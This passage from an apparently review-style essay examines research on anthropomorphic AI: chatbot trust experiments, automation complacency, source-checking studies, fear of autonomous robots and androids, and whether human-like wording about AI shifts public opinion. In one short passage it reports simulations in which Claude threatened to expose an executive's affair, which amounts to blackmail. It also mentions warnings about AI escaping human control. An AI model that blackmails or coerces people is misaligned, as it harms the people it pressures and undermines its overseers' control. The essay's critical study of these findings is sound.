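The researchers randomised the designs, but not how human-like participants found the adviser or how much they trusted it. Someone who likes chatbots may rate any chatbot as both human-like and competent. Someone who thinks the investment is safe may think better of the adviser for recommending it, in which case perceived risk affects trust rather than the reverse. Participants gave all these ratings after the chat, so the order of the steps is an assumption. Multiplying the paths shows how large the indirect effect would be if that order were correct, but can't test whether it is. Reani and colleagues acknowledge that their results suggest, but do not prove, that trust lowers perceived risk.

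An experimenter could test that step directly by varying trust at random while keeping the adviser equally human-like. For instance, some participants could see a good record of past recommendations and others a mediocre one.

Even if the assumed order is right, the effect of the design itself would be tiny. Moving from the most machine-like adviser to the most human-like one raised perceived human-likeness by 0.572 points, and following that through cognitive trust gives

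0.572 × 0.218 × (−0.359) = −0.045,

or less than a twentieth of a point on a seven-point scale. The corresponding increase in cognitive trust would be about an eighth of a point, which the experiment could easily have missed with around 157 people per design. The lack of a significant effect of design on trust therefore doesn't refute the chain, though it suggests that any effect in this setting was small.

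### More human-like, but no more trusted

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) reports two larger experiments in several countries. In the first, 1,100 people in ten countries chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68 per cent rated it as somewhat or completely human-like, and 75 per cent rated it as conscious. In the AIMS survey, by contrast, fewer than one in five Americans said that any existing AI was sentient.

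The participants' explanations make that result less startling. When the researchers asked what had made the chatbot seem human or not, 32 per cent mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24 per cent its understanding of their perspective and 22.5 per cent its response speed. Fewer than 0.5 per cent mentioned consciousness. Many people evidently agree that a chatbot is conscious when they read the claim in a questionnaire, but don't think of it otherwise.

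The second experiment tested four versions of the chatbot based on these answers. Each of 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States talked to one version. The first had a human name, an emoji of a person, an informal tone and varying response times. The second was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions. The third had both sets of features, and the fourth had neither. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets 0.39 points more human-like than the version with neither.

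Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used a trust game to measure trust through behaviour. Each participant had 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that amount, and the chatbot decided how much to return. For example, if someone sends 40 points, the chatbot gets 120. If it returns 50, the person ends up with 110, but if it returns nothing, the person has 60. Sending more is therefore worthwhile only for someone who expects the chatbot to share.

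People sent almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (d = 0.002). An equivalence test ruled out effects as large as d = 0.20, and across the comparisons between versions, the data were about 12 to 35 times as probable under no effect as under an effect. Participants also did not report significantly more trust overall. However, the most human-like version led people to send more messages than the least human-like one did (d = 0.25).

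However, the game measures an unusual kind of trust. Participants knew that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points, and someone can doubt that a chatbot will share money while believing its answers about tax law. The conversations were also about harmless topics, and Schimmelpfennig and colleagues warn that the results might differ when people want medical or financial advice. Three of the four researchers work at Google, which sells chatbots, and the fourth did the work while there. They say an upload problem kept them from formally registering their plan for the second experiment before they collected the data.

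Their explanation is that the human-like versions did not seem more competent or intelligent. This fits the other two experiments reasonably well. In the financial adviser study, only cognitive trust, which concerns competence, lowered perceived risk. In the driving simulator, the name and voice led people to rate the car as smarter and better at planning, and this was the experiment in which a human-like design increased a measure of trust. Perhaps a human-like manner increases trust mainly when it makes a system seem more capable. But none of the three experiments was designed to test this idea, and they differ in many other ways.

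Other research better supports the simple version of the chain. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) which found that anthropomorphism reliably increased trust in robots and similar agents. In a 2025 experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, people trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more, even though its advice was objectively worse.

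Averages across six countries could also hide opposite effects. In Brazil, human-like design increased reported trust. In Japan, the version with a name and informal tone but without the extra warmth reduced both reported trust and willingness to use the chatbot again. But with only about 100 people per version in each country, the study could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.40 or more. Some differences will also appear by chance across so many countries and measures. The researchers call the comparisons exploratory, so it is too early to design different chatbots for Brazil and Japan on this evidence.

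### Automation complacency

Trust makes people less safe only if they check too little as a result. Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, investigated this problem long before chatbots. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, which covered aviation, medicine and the military. It describes complacency as a tendency to rely on automated advice, and automation bias as a tendency to adopt that advice without verifying it independently. Parasuraman and Manzey explained both by how people divide their limited attention. People skip checks most when they have a lot else to think about.

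*Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of error that result. Suppose the agency's chatbot flags doubtful phrases in a contract. If it flags a correct phrase and Ines changes it, she has followed bad advice, which is an error of commission. If it fails to flag a mistranslated clause and she doesn't notice the mistake, she makes an error of omission. The opposite problem is disuse, in which people ignore a reliable system, often because it has given too many false alarms.

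A helpful-looking explanation can apparently make people less cautious about an AI even when it has no human-like features, such as a name or photo. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants used different kinds of supporting information to judge whether an AI's answers were accurate. They missed more of the AI's errors when a language model wrote an explanation and also recommended a decision. They did not say that they trusted this explanation more than the other material, but it seemed to increase their trust in the AI that had written the answers.

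The same research suggests ways to keep people alert without making a chatbot less friendly. *Trusting the Tool* describes cognitive forcing, which reduces over-reliance by, for example, asking people to decide for themselves before they see the AI's recommendation. Ines might translate a difficult clause herself before looking at the chatbot's version, though that would use up much of the time the agency bought the chatbot to save. Explanations can also help if checking the AI's answer is easier than doing the task alone.

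### Counting the checks

Users' own accounts suggest that they are fairly sensible about when to check an AI's answers. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 192 users in the German-speaking world described how they dealt with false answers. They said they often verified results that mattered to them professionally or personally, but usually accepted answers to everyday questions without checking. This may be reasonable, since a wrong answer about a film's release date does little harm. But people may not remember how often they check, or may not want to admit that they don't.

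In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 participants six multiple-choice questions, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. A chatbot answered each question first, getting three right and three wrong. Participants could then question it further, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension logged the pages they visited. Part of the experiment varied the chatbot's manner. A neutral version gave plain answers, while a warm version gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and an opening "Amazing question!"

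Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked sources, but the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high with the warm chatbot. This supports part of the chain, since friendliness made people more likely to accept a mistake, though apparently not by making them look at fewer sources.

The result is also uncertain. The margin of error runs from almost no difference to nearly four times the odds, and warmth did not significantly reduce the number of correct answers people gave when the chatbot was wrong. Agreement with the chatbot's correct answers rose by almost as much, although that increase just missed statistical significance, so warmth may make people more likely to agree whether the chatbot is right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues call warmth's influence "critical", which is too strong for one uncertain result among many tests.

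Checking depended far more on the person than on the question or the chatbot's manner. Of the 199 participants, 82 visited ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. People who said they trusted chatbots were much less likely to visit these websites, as the chain predicts. But participants answered the trust questions after the task, so trust may have reduced checking, or people who didn't check may have ended up trusting the chatbot more because they hadn't discovered any mistakes.

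*Verification Without Distrust* (2026) proposes that checking may be a routine that doesn't depend on trust. Someone can look up every legal term out of professional habit, however much she trusts the tool. The participants who checked every time fit this idea, but the strong association between trust and checking doesn't.

The experiment may have missed some of the most complacent people. Yazan and colleagues excluded as careless anyone who agreed with the chatbot on every question and finished in under five minutes. Some may have been careless, but a complacent user would also accept every answer quickly. The remaining participants knew that software was recording their browsing and had a search button beside every question, so they may have checked more than they would at home.

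Checking did not always help either. Visits to other AI tools predicted more correct answers, but visits to ordinary websites did not. The researchers had chosen questions on which search results were often misleading, so this doesn't mean that looking things up is useless. Trust had no clear overall effect on accuracy, because it helped people when the chatbot was right and hurt them when it was wrong. In an earlier study by Kaiser and colleagues, ChatGPT users visited fewer websites than Google users but did no worse, so they may simply have saved time.

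### A tool in use and a danger to society

Complacency about a tool is different from complacency about AI as a danger to society. If Ines stops checking translations, an angry client may soon tell her about a mistake, and she can start checking again. But she can't reduce the dangers of superintelligence by reading her contracts more carefully. Precautions against those would be things like voting, donating or supporting a law.

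How cautiously people use a chatbot can easily differ from how much they worry about AI in general. Ines might accept every sentence the chatbot writes and still sign a petition for strict limits on AI, much as someone can rely on a car every day and worry about climate change. Karl might check every line because he resents the chatbot, yet never think about where the technology is heading.

The two kinds of caution could also be connected. If years of friendly and reliable help make warnings about AI seem far-fetched, a human-like manner could reduce both. It could also make people check a chatbot's work less but worry about AI more, because a chatbot that seems clever enough to trust with a contract may also seem clever enough to be dangerous. The studies of Iris, the financial adviser, the trust game and the warm chatbot did not measure how dangerous participants think AI is to society,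 so they can't show which of these possibilities is right. An experiment could test this by giving people either a warm or a neutral chatbot for several months, planting errors to measure how much they check, and comparing how seriously the two groups take AI's wider dangers.

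## When a human-like machine seems threatening

Ines trusts the chatbot partly because it seems to understand contracts and plan its work, but Karl could find the same abilities alarming. Anthis and colleagues point out that seeing a system as sentient can make it seem more capable of acting, and therefore of posing a threat.

People might also feel threatened by a machine they don't expect to harm anyone. If it resembles humans closely enough, it may seem to take away something that made them special. Researchers have mostly studied this fear separately from the fear of harm, by showing people what a machine looks like rather than describing what it can do.

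### An assistant called Corion

Stories about AI often combine autonomy with sentience, so a robot in a film starts to feel and disobey at about the same time. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026), in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, tried to separate the two. They began with three pilot studies of 374 Americans. In the first, 124 people defined both words, linking autonomy to independence, freedom and control, and sentience to feeling, thinking and awareness. In the second, 100 people ranked the capacities that belong to each. Free will came up for both, which suggests that people don't naturally separate the two. In the third, the researchers tested their descriptions on 150 people.

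The researchers preregistered their hypotheses and plans for the four main experiments, which involved 2,702 Americans from Prolific. Everyone read about Corion, a fictional assistant that does calculations and looks up information. In one version, Corion was autonomous and responded to a cool breeze by turning itself on, dropping its calculations and reading about wind and heat. In another, it was sentient and felt intense pleasure at the breeze. Other versions explicitly described Corion as lacking one or both capacities. All participants then read that Corion's boss had blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

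Participants rated Corion's mind, then answered questions about how people should treat "robots/AIs" in general, whether robots/AIs might harm people now or in the future, and whether governments should ban some advanced kinds. The first experiment varied only autonomy and the second only sentience. The third and fourth varied both, using all four combinations, and the fourth left out the words "autonomy" and "sentience" in case they called up ideas participants already had.

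The table gives the effects on perceived harm and support for bans as d. For the last two experiments, Pauketat and colleagues report F statistics, which are converted to d using the approximation d ≈ 2√(F ÷ degrees of freedom). For example, autonomy's effect on perceived harm in the fourth experiment is 2√(4.10 ÷ 1,447) = 0.11.

| Experiment (participants) | Autonomy and perceived harm | Sentience and perceived harm | Autonomy and support for bans | Sentience and support for bans |
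|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (254) | 0.28 | not varied | no clear effect | not varied |
| 2 (256) | not varied | 0.32 | not varied | 0.30 |
| 3 (741) | 0.24 | no clear effect | no clear effect | −0.15 |
| 4 (1,451) | 0.11 | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

Autonomy made AI seem more harmful in all three experiments that varied it, but the effect was small, and smallest in the largest experiment. At d = 0.11, a random person who read about an autonomous Corion would have about a 53 per cent chance of being more worried than one who read about a non-autonomous Corion.

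Sentience raised perceived harm only in the second experiment, perhaps because participants assumed that a sentient Corion would also act on its own. They rated its autonomy about 37 points out of 100 higher than the non-sentient version's, although the text hadn't mentioned autonomy. In the later experiments, where participants were told whether Corion was autonomous, sentience no longer clearly affected fear. An exploratory analysis of the fourth experiment also suggested that sentience affects fear through perceived autonomy. But Pauketat and colleagues note that the results may also have changed because they ran the third experiment after ChatGPT had changed the news about AI.

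Sentience had a much larger effect than autonomy on how much of a mind people saw in Corion. In the fourth experiment, the same conversion gives about d = 2.0 for sentience and 0.7 for autonomy. The difference was smaller for moral consideration. On questions about treating AI with respect and not damaging it, the effects were about 0.28 for sentience and 0.24 for autonomy.

Pauketat and colleagues also pooled the results of all four experiments and found an average effect of d = 0.90 for sentience (95 per cent confidence interval 0.59 to 1.22) and 0.70 for autonomy (0.38 to 1.01). Each figure averages seven outcomes, including how autonomous and how sentient Corion seemed, which participants had just read about. Sentience still had the larger overall effect without those two outcomes, but the averages combine large effects on mind perception with small ones on fear, and autonomy's effect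 on perceived harm was never close to 0.70.

The experiments found no clear effect of autonomy on support for bans, but they may have missed a small one. People who thought AI more harmful also supported bans more, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58. If worry causes support, and the correlation shows how strongly, the small increases in worry that autonomy produced would raise support for bans by d = 0.06 to 0.14, which is too little for any of these experiments to detect reliably. The bans were also only loosely related to Corion, and one of them concerned AI-enhanced humans. In earlier research that Pauketat and colleagues cite, describing a robot as autonomous did increase support for halting robotics research. Sentience raised support for bans in one experiment, lowered it in the next and made no clear difference in the last, so it is a poor basis for predicting support.

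### The blurred boundary

Ferrari, Paladino and Jetten (2016), in *Blurring human-machine distinctions*, propose a different source of fear. They apply Tajfel and Turner's idea about similar out-groups to robots, and argue that a machine that resembles humans too closely threatens the distinction between humans and machines. They compare such a machine to an impostor. In an earlier study, gay participants thought that a straight person who claimed to be gay blurred the line between the two groups. An android, a robot that looks exactly like a person, can't decide to deceive anyone, but people might still mistake it for a human.

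This idea resembles the uncanny valley, the theory that people like robots more as they become more human-like, until a close but imperfect likeness repels them. But that theory is about unease with a particular robot, while Ferrari and colleagues wanted to explain why people worry about what such robots will do to humanity.

In the first study, 182 people each saw photos of one type of robot: a mechanical robot (such as a robot snake), a humanoid with a head and limbs but visible machinery, or an android. They then rated their agreement with four statements on a seven-point scale, including that the robot seemed to lessen the value of human existence and that it would soon control humans. Average agreement, the measure of perceived damage, was 2.19 for mechanical robots, 2.62 for humanoids and 3.23 for androids. The difference between androids and mechanical robots is fairly large (about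 d = 0.74). But even androids scored below the midpoint of 4, so participants on average disagreed that androids would do such damage.

Participants also saw more of a mind in androids, which could have explained the extra worry. Ferrari and colleagues found that ratings of human-like appearance statistically accounted for that worry, while ratings of experience, the capacity to feel, did not. They conclude that appearance was responsible rather than the attribution of mind. That goes too far, because they did not test agency in this way, and the Corion experiments suggest that agency is more frightening than experience. Their measure of appearance also included the statement "I think the robot looks too much like a human". Anyone who agrees with "too much" is already objecting to the robot, so the measure partly overlaps with the worry it is supposed to explain.

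In the second study, 51 psychology students, all but two of them women, rated all three types of robot. They thought that androids did the most to undermine the distinction between humans and machines, and this perception accounted for the greater damage they expected from androids.

*I, Robot* (Müller, Gao and colleagues, 2020) found the same pattern among students in the Netherlands. In the first of its three studies, ratings of perceived damage averaged 4.12 for androids and 2.02 for mechanical robots. How much agency and experience people attributed to each type did not generally explain why androids blurred the boundary between humans and machines, but higher ratings of either went with greater perceived damage. A lifelike face and an apparent mind may therefore cause fear in separate ways, the face by making it harder to say what is special about humans and the mind by making a robot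 seem capable of doing harm.

*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (2025) reports three experiments in China that tested whether agency is enough to blur the boundary between humans and machines when a machine, like a chatbot, doesn't look human. Some participants read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency. Others read that robots were still in their infancy, with examples such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In the second experiment, with 350 people, those who read about robots with remarkable agency scored 5.10 out of 7 on a measure of "distinctiveness threat", compared with 4.09 for the others (d = 0.84).

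That is a much larger effect than autonomy had on perceived harm in the Corion experiments, but the two measures are very different. The distinctiveness items, adapted from Ferrari and colleagues, measure whether people think the differences between machines and humans have become "increasingly flimsy" and whether they think robots blur the boundary. A person can agree with both and not mind. The result shows that capable software makes the boundary seem less clear, but not how many people find that frightening.

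The same experiments examined how people adjust when machines acquire a human trait. Karl, for example, might decide that caring about the reader is what makes someone human, and that translating never was. In the first experiment, with 240 people, those who read about highly capable robots rated abilities such as planning and thought as less essential to humans than those who read about limited ones did (d = 0.59). The second experiment showed a similar change for agency but none for experience. However, the scale ran from "more essential for robots" to "more essential for humans", so participants may have decided that these abilities matter more for robots without changing their minds about humans.

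In a third experiment, researchers tried to vary the threat directly by telling 330 people either that robots' behaviour showed human-like agency or that it did not. This also changed how much agency robots seemed to have, so the result can't show that the threat itself made people value agency less.

If agency can blur the boundary, a label might be enough to blur it. In *When the Source Is Artificial*, Gabbiadini, Manfredi and colleagues (2026) showed 138 people, nearly all Italian and mostly women, a nine-second video of a basketball going through a hoop. Two groups saw the same video, but one read that an AI system had generated it and the other that a professional had filmed it. Two more groups saw flawed videos. In the AI version, the ball passed through the rim in a physically impossible way, and the human version was shaky and pixelated.

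Identity threat averaged 4.20 out of 7 when people believed that AI had made the video and 3.53 when they believed that a person had. Flaws in the video made no significant difference to identity threat, even though an obvious mistake might have reassured people that AI can't yet match human skill. Realistic threat did not differ significantly between the AI and human videos.

The study does not rule out that AI video makes people worry about jobs as well as threatening their identity. The two kinds of threat were very closely related, with a correlation of 0.80, and Gabbiadini and colleagues analysed the label's effect on each separately without testing whether it was larger for one than the other. A sample of 138 could also easily miss a modest effect on realistic threat. The label did not significantly change how willing people were to use AI, so a slightly stronger sense of threat after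 one short video may have little practical effect.

### Losing a job to a machine

Granulo, Fuchs and Puntoni (2019), in *Psychological reactions to human versus robotic job replacement*, found that people tended to prefer a human replacement to a robot when they considered other workers' jobs, but preferred a robot when they considered losing their own. People felt that being replaced by a robot would threaten their sense of self less than being replaced by another person, but would threaten their economic future more.

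Granulo's team also surveyed 296 manufacturing workers. According to Big Think, a third of them expected technology to replace them soon, yet they preferred being replaced by robots to being replaced by other people.

This seems to be because people compare themselves with other people more than with machines. If the agency gave Karl's contracts to another translator, he might wonder what she does better than he does. Losing them to software would reflect less on his worth as a translator, because he never expected to work at its speed. Boston University's *Do people prefer being replaced by a robot* adds that people notice this threat to the self more when the job is their own, which is why the preference reverses.

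This finding is compatible with the blurred-boundary account because the two concern different kinds of identity. Granulo and colleagues studied how losing a job affects a person's self-worth, while Ferrari and colleagues studied what makes humans distinct as a group. Karl could feel that losing to software doesn't diminish his own worth and still feel that it makes humans less special. He could also be more afraid for his income than if a person had replaced him, since he might one day outperform a human rival but can hardly expect to become cheaper than software. Christoph Fuchs, one of the researchers on the job-loss study, says in the Technical University of Munich's *Study assesses psychological impact of job losses through technology* that people who lose their jobs to robots need new skills more than help with self-esteem.

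The research dates from 2019, before chatbots could hold long conversations. If people feel less threatened by machines than by other people because they don't compare themselves with machines, the difference should shrink when a machine seems more human. A translator might then take it more personally to lose work to "Alex", a program with a photo and a friendly manner, than to a nameless program.

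### Reconciling trust with fear

In the trust experiments, human-like design seemed to increase trust mainly when it made a system look more capable, while in the Corion experiments, autonomy increased fear. Most mind perception research counts both competence and autonomy as agency, but doing a task well is different from choosing which task to do. People might therefore trust a capable machine that seems to serve them, but fear it if it seems to have its own goals.

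The stereotype content model, a theory of how people judge human groups, makes a similar distinction. As Gabbiadini and colleagues describe it, people judge a group by its competence and its warmth, which includes whether its intentions seem good. People both admire and distrust a group that seems competent but whose intentions are unclear. They tend to rate AI as highly competent but disagree about its warmth. This could explain why some people trust AI and others fear it, although the study that collected those ratings did not measure threat.

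Warmth might also explain why a human-like appearance sometimes helps. Yogeeswaran and colleagues (2016) cite research in which people vandalised human-like robots less and treated them less harshly than machine-like ones. Resemblance to humans can apparently both protect a robot and make people wary of it.

The most directly supported part of this explanation is that different capacities have different effects. Pauketat and colleagues varied autonomy and sentience independently, and only autonomy consistently raised perceived harm. Every version of Corion did the same kind of work, so its stated skills can't explain the result, although participants may have assumed that the autonomous version was cleverer. But the researchers did not measure trust, so they can't show that the same attribution raises trust in one situation and fear in another.

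None of these experiments separately varied whether the machine served its user. The autonomous Corion dropped its calculations to read about the weather, so people may have disliked its independence or just its neglect of the job. An experimenter could separate these by having Corion act on its own initiative in two versions, first to finish the user's work early and then to pursue an interest of its own. If service matters, people should trust the first version more and fear it less.

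The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. Participants in the trust experiments answered questions about a particular car or adviser, while those in the Corion experiments answered questions about the harm that robots and AIs in general might do. Both sets of results could therefore be right without a special theory to connect them.

The explanation fits the blurred-boundary findings least well. A perfectly obedient android would still look human, so if people worry about blurring the boundary between humans and machines, its obedience shouldn't reassure them. Obedience might even worry them more if it made androids popular enough to be everywhere.

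The chatbot helps Ines with her translation contracts, but Karl is losing his to it. Even if they agreed about how well it plans and how little it feels, Karl would still have more reason to call it a threat.

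## Whether human-like language in public debate changes opinion

Ines and Karl chose the words "friend" and "rival" themselves, after working alongside the chatbot. People who have never used one rely more on journalists, companies and campaigners to describe it, and these writers say that a model "thinks", "learns" or "hallucinates". Critics say these words give readers a false idea of what AI can do. Their criticism is about how people describe AI, which writers can change without changing a chatbot's name, voice or manner.

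### The argument against "thinks"

The complaint is older than today's chatbots. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised programmers who gave part of a program a name like "UNDERSTAND", because he thought they were mainly fooling themselves. He suggested calling that part "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood anything, according to *Wishful mnemonics* (2023).

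Critics now worry more about the public. They argue that a human word suggests a human capability. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates" when it states something false, for example, may suggest that it perceives things. In their view, readers then overestimate the system or misunderstand how it fails, so they trust it too much or blame it for harm that a company caused, and may support policies based on the same mistake.

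In *Anthropomorphism in AI*, Placani (2024) calls anthropomorphism both a form of hype and a fallacy. The fallacy can be an error of fact, such as attributing a quality to a machine that lacks it, or an error of inference, such as concluding that a robot is friendly because it waved. She argues that human-like language can influence people's quick judgements even if they would reject the description on reflection. She worries most that readers will think AI acts on intentions. They may then judge its character, expect it to behave accordingly and misplace their trust or blame. Their judgement could still happen to be right, but their reasoning would be faulty.

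At least one of Placani's examples is unconvincing. She cites a study in which health professionals rated 45 per cent of ChatGPT's answers to patients as empathetic, compared with under 5 per cent of doctors' answers, and she treats these ratings as attributing empathy to the chatbot. But the raters were judging the answers, and a reader can call a letter kind without knowing anything about its author.

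Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* applies the argument to policy. When a journalist writes that a system "decided" something, it is less clear who is responsible than when she writes that a company configured, tested and deployed the system. Karl might read that AI is taking translators' jobs and forget that his own managers bought the chatbot.

In a 2026 paper, Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender argued that AI systems need more accurate names. Bender and Inie made the case to a wider audience in Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI*. They concede that the new phrases may feel awkward at first, but point out that people learn habits of speech from each other. Even "AI tools" may be misleading, and after reading the paper, Glessmer (2026), an academic who writes about teaching, decided to say "AI products" instead, because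 companies sell them for profit.

### The argument for human comparisons

Bukowski (2025) argues in *The anthropomorphic hype and its Bard* that human-like language about AI is harmful in some public uses and constructive in others. It is probably most justified when a system pursues a goal or deceives people, because human words describe such behaviour briefly and make clear what to guard against.

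One of the texts used by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* describes simulations in which Claude, a model made by Anthropic, threatened to reveal an executive's affair to his wife and superiors. "Blackmail" describes this well, and a writer can use the word without believing that Claude has feelings. Few readers would see the danger if the writer said instead that the model produced text containing a conditional disclosure of private information.

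An older warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, complicates this argument. In a 2008 book chapter, he recalled old science-fiction magazine covers on which an alien monster carries off a woman, as if a creature with an entirely different origin would share human desires. He thought people made the same mistake when they expected AI to have human motives. In his view, a powerful AI that hated no one could still destroy humanity because it had other uses for the matter people are made of.

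Yudkowsky and Placani both object to attributing human motives to machines, but he fears that it will lead people to overlook a real danger, while she fears that it will exaggerate what current systems can do. Yudkowsky's warning also suggests a distinction between words for behaviour and words for motives. "Blackmail" mostly describes what the model did, whereas "spite" would describe why it did so, and readers watching for spite may not worry about a system that shows none.

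### Sixteen invented products

*From “AI” to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Druga and colleagues, 2024) tested whether human-like descriptions make people trust a product more. Three of the four researchers also wrote the 2026 paper against such language, so they probably did not design the study to defend it.

The researchers invented 16 products in eight pairs, such as two drones or two legal advisers, and wrote two short pitches for each product. The human-like pitch described the product as something that thinks, acts, communicates or has brain-like parts, and the plain pitch did not. For example, an assistant called Cameron was "powered by artificial intelligence" in one version and "powered by automatic pattern matching" in the other. They showed each pair to 954 people, mostly from South Africa and the UK, with a human-like pitch for one product, chosen at random, and a plain pitch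 for the other.

Participants said which product in each pair they would personally trust more, which would give its users better output, or both. If the wording made no difference, about half the choices should have gone to products with human-like pitches. For personal trust, people chose the human-like pitch 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, or 51 per cent to 49. For better output, the counts were 2,529 and 2,439. Neither difference was statistically significant.

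Wording may have mattered for one pair of recommendation systems. In the first study, according to the published counts, 74 per cent of participants chose re-Commender when it had the human-like pitch and its rival had the plain one. When the pitches were swapped, 58 per cent did. In the second study, which used a different kind of human-like language for this pair, the shares were 66 and 58 per cent, and the preference was no longer significant. With so many products and comparisons, the first result could be partly chance.

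Inie and colleagues also report that people preferred the plain pitch for one legal adviser, Judy, but the human-like pitch for its rival, JurisDecide. Their counts for the first study don't really support this. Only 138 people saw the human-like Judy beside the plain JurisDecide, while 177 saw the reverse, so the plain Judy and the human-like JurisDecide had more chances to be chosen. Of the people who saw each version, 43 per cent chose the human-like Judy and 50 per cent the plain one, while 50 per cent chose the human-like JurisDecide and 57 per cent the plain one. Both products did slightly better with plain wording, so the apparent difference between them comes from the unequal groups.

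Participants' comments help explain why wording made so little difference overall. Many distrusted both products and chose the one that could do less damage. A few misunderstood the plain pitches. One participant trusted Cameron with data "more than any AI", not realising that "automatic pattern matching" was AI. Another thought JurisDecide would be more accurate because it didn't use neural networks, but the researchers had only replaced that term with "weighted networks". Plain language can also create misplaced trust if readers don't recognise what it describes.

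### Five reading packets

A pitch of fewer than 80 words may be too short to change anyone's mind about AI. Hou and colleagues gave people seven or eight pages to read and asked about much more than trust. They recruited US residents on Prolific and sought people without a background in computer science or AI. They collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 and kept 815 after excluding people who did badly on a reading test.

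Each participant read one of five packets of excerpts from three published articles. Two packets explained large language models, and two explained recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. The researchers edited each pair into a human-like version and a plain one with the same facts. They changed verbs people associate with humans and whether AI was doing something or people were using it to do something. For example, the human-like version says that nobody fully understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain one refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

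The fifth packet, called Doomsday, contained explicit warnings in excerpts from a paper on catastrophic AI risks, a news article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail simulations. It was there to check whether a single reading session could change opinions at all.

Before and after reading, participants answered questions on five topics: who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works and whether AI is good for society. The researchers divided the answers into 13 outcomes.

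They used a difference-in-differences estimate, which compares how much two groups changed instead of where they ended up. The reason is clear from the question about society, where a higher score means a more positive view. After reading about language models, people with the human-like packet scored 2.33 and people with the plain packet 1.97. It looks as if human-like wording made people more positive by 0.36 points, but the groups had differed by just as much before they read anything, with scores of 2.20 and 1.84. The estimate is

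(2.33 − 2.20) − (1.97 − 1.84) = 0.13 − 0.13 = 0.

Both groups became slightly more positive, by the same amount, so there is no sign that the wording mattered. The table gives the average changes, on five-point scales, for this question and two other topics.

| Change after reading, from Hou and colleagues | Language models, human-like | Language models, plain | Recommendation systems, human-like | Recommendation systems, plain | Doomsday |
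|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive view of AI's effect on society | +0.13 | +0.13 | +0.10 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.18 | +0.27 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.32 |
| Worry about losing control | −0.29 | −0.41 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.14 |

When the researchers combined the data for the two technologies, they found evidence that wording had no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes. The data for these outcomes were between 3.8 and 9.2 times as probable if wording had no effect as if it had one. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive, with a factor of 1.8. No difference between the human-like and plain packets was statistically significant for either technology.

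The results on responsibility are relevant to the worry that human-like language protects companies. The plain packet on recommendation systems described companies using these systems to influence what people buy and watch, while the human-like packet described the systems themselves as doing the influencing. But the wording hardly changed how much responsibility people assigned to developers, with a combined Bayes factor of 6.4 in favour of no effect. The questions were about cases such as users making mistakes with chatbots, so the results don't show how readers would judge a news story about a particular company.

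### How small an effect the study could rule out

A Bayes factor depends partly on how large an effect the researchers expect if there is one. Hou and colleagues described the possible effects with a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of an eighth of the width of each scale, or 0.5 points on a five-point question. This implies a 42 per cent chance that any effect of wording on views of AI's social impact is at least 0.40 points, the amount by which the Doomsday packet changed them. Even a committed critic of human-like language might expect a smaller effect from replacing "thinks" with "processes".

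The researchers repeated the analysis expecting effects half as large. The number of outcomes with moderate evidence for no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. They describe the results as generally consistent, which is true in that no outcome shifted to evidence for an effect. But the study is much better at ruling out large effects than small ones.

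### What explicit warnings changed

The Doomsday packet made people's views of AI's social impact more negative (Bayes factor over 147,000 in favour of a change). Their confidence in safety testing also fell (Bayes factor about 37). The questions about testing differed before and after reading, which could in principle explain the drop. But the other four groups answered the same questions and their confidence rose, so the packet is a more likely cause.

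The results on losing control are hard to interpret because participants rated different statements before and after reading. The first set was mild, such as that AI can influence people's opinions. The second was stronger, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. The researchers found no clear change among people who read the Doomsday packet, although it included several pages about machines escaping human control. Agreement fell in all five groups, but by only 0.14 points in the Doomsday group, compared with an average of about 0.54 in the other four. The warnings may therefore have increased worry by around 0.4 points, though the researchers did not test this comparison.

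They also asked people to describe a picture of a chatbot conversation before and after reading, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases. They say there is "strong evidence" that the Doomsday packet led people to use more of these phrases, but the Bayes factor is 2.671. By the scale in their appendix, anything between one third and 3 is weak or inconclusive, and they call a similar factor of 2.893 "weak" a few lines later. The pictures before and after were also different, so the study doesn't establish that warnings about AI make people write about it in more human terms.

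### Whether warnings of extinction distract from present harms

Some critics also feared that talk of human extinction would distract people from problems such as bias and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the editors of *Nature*, who shared this fear, urged people in 2023 to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today.

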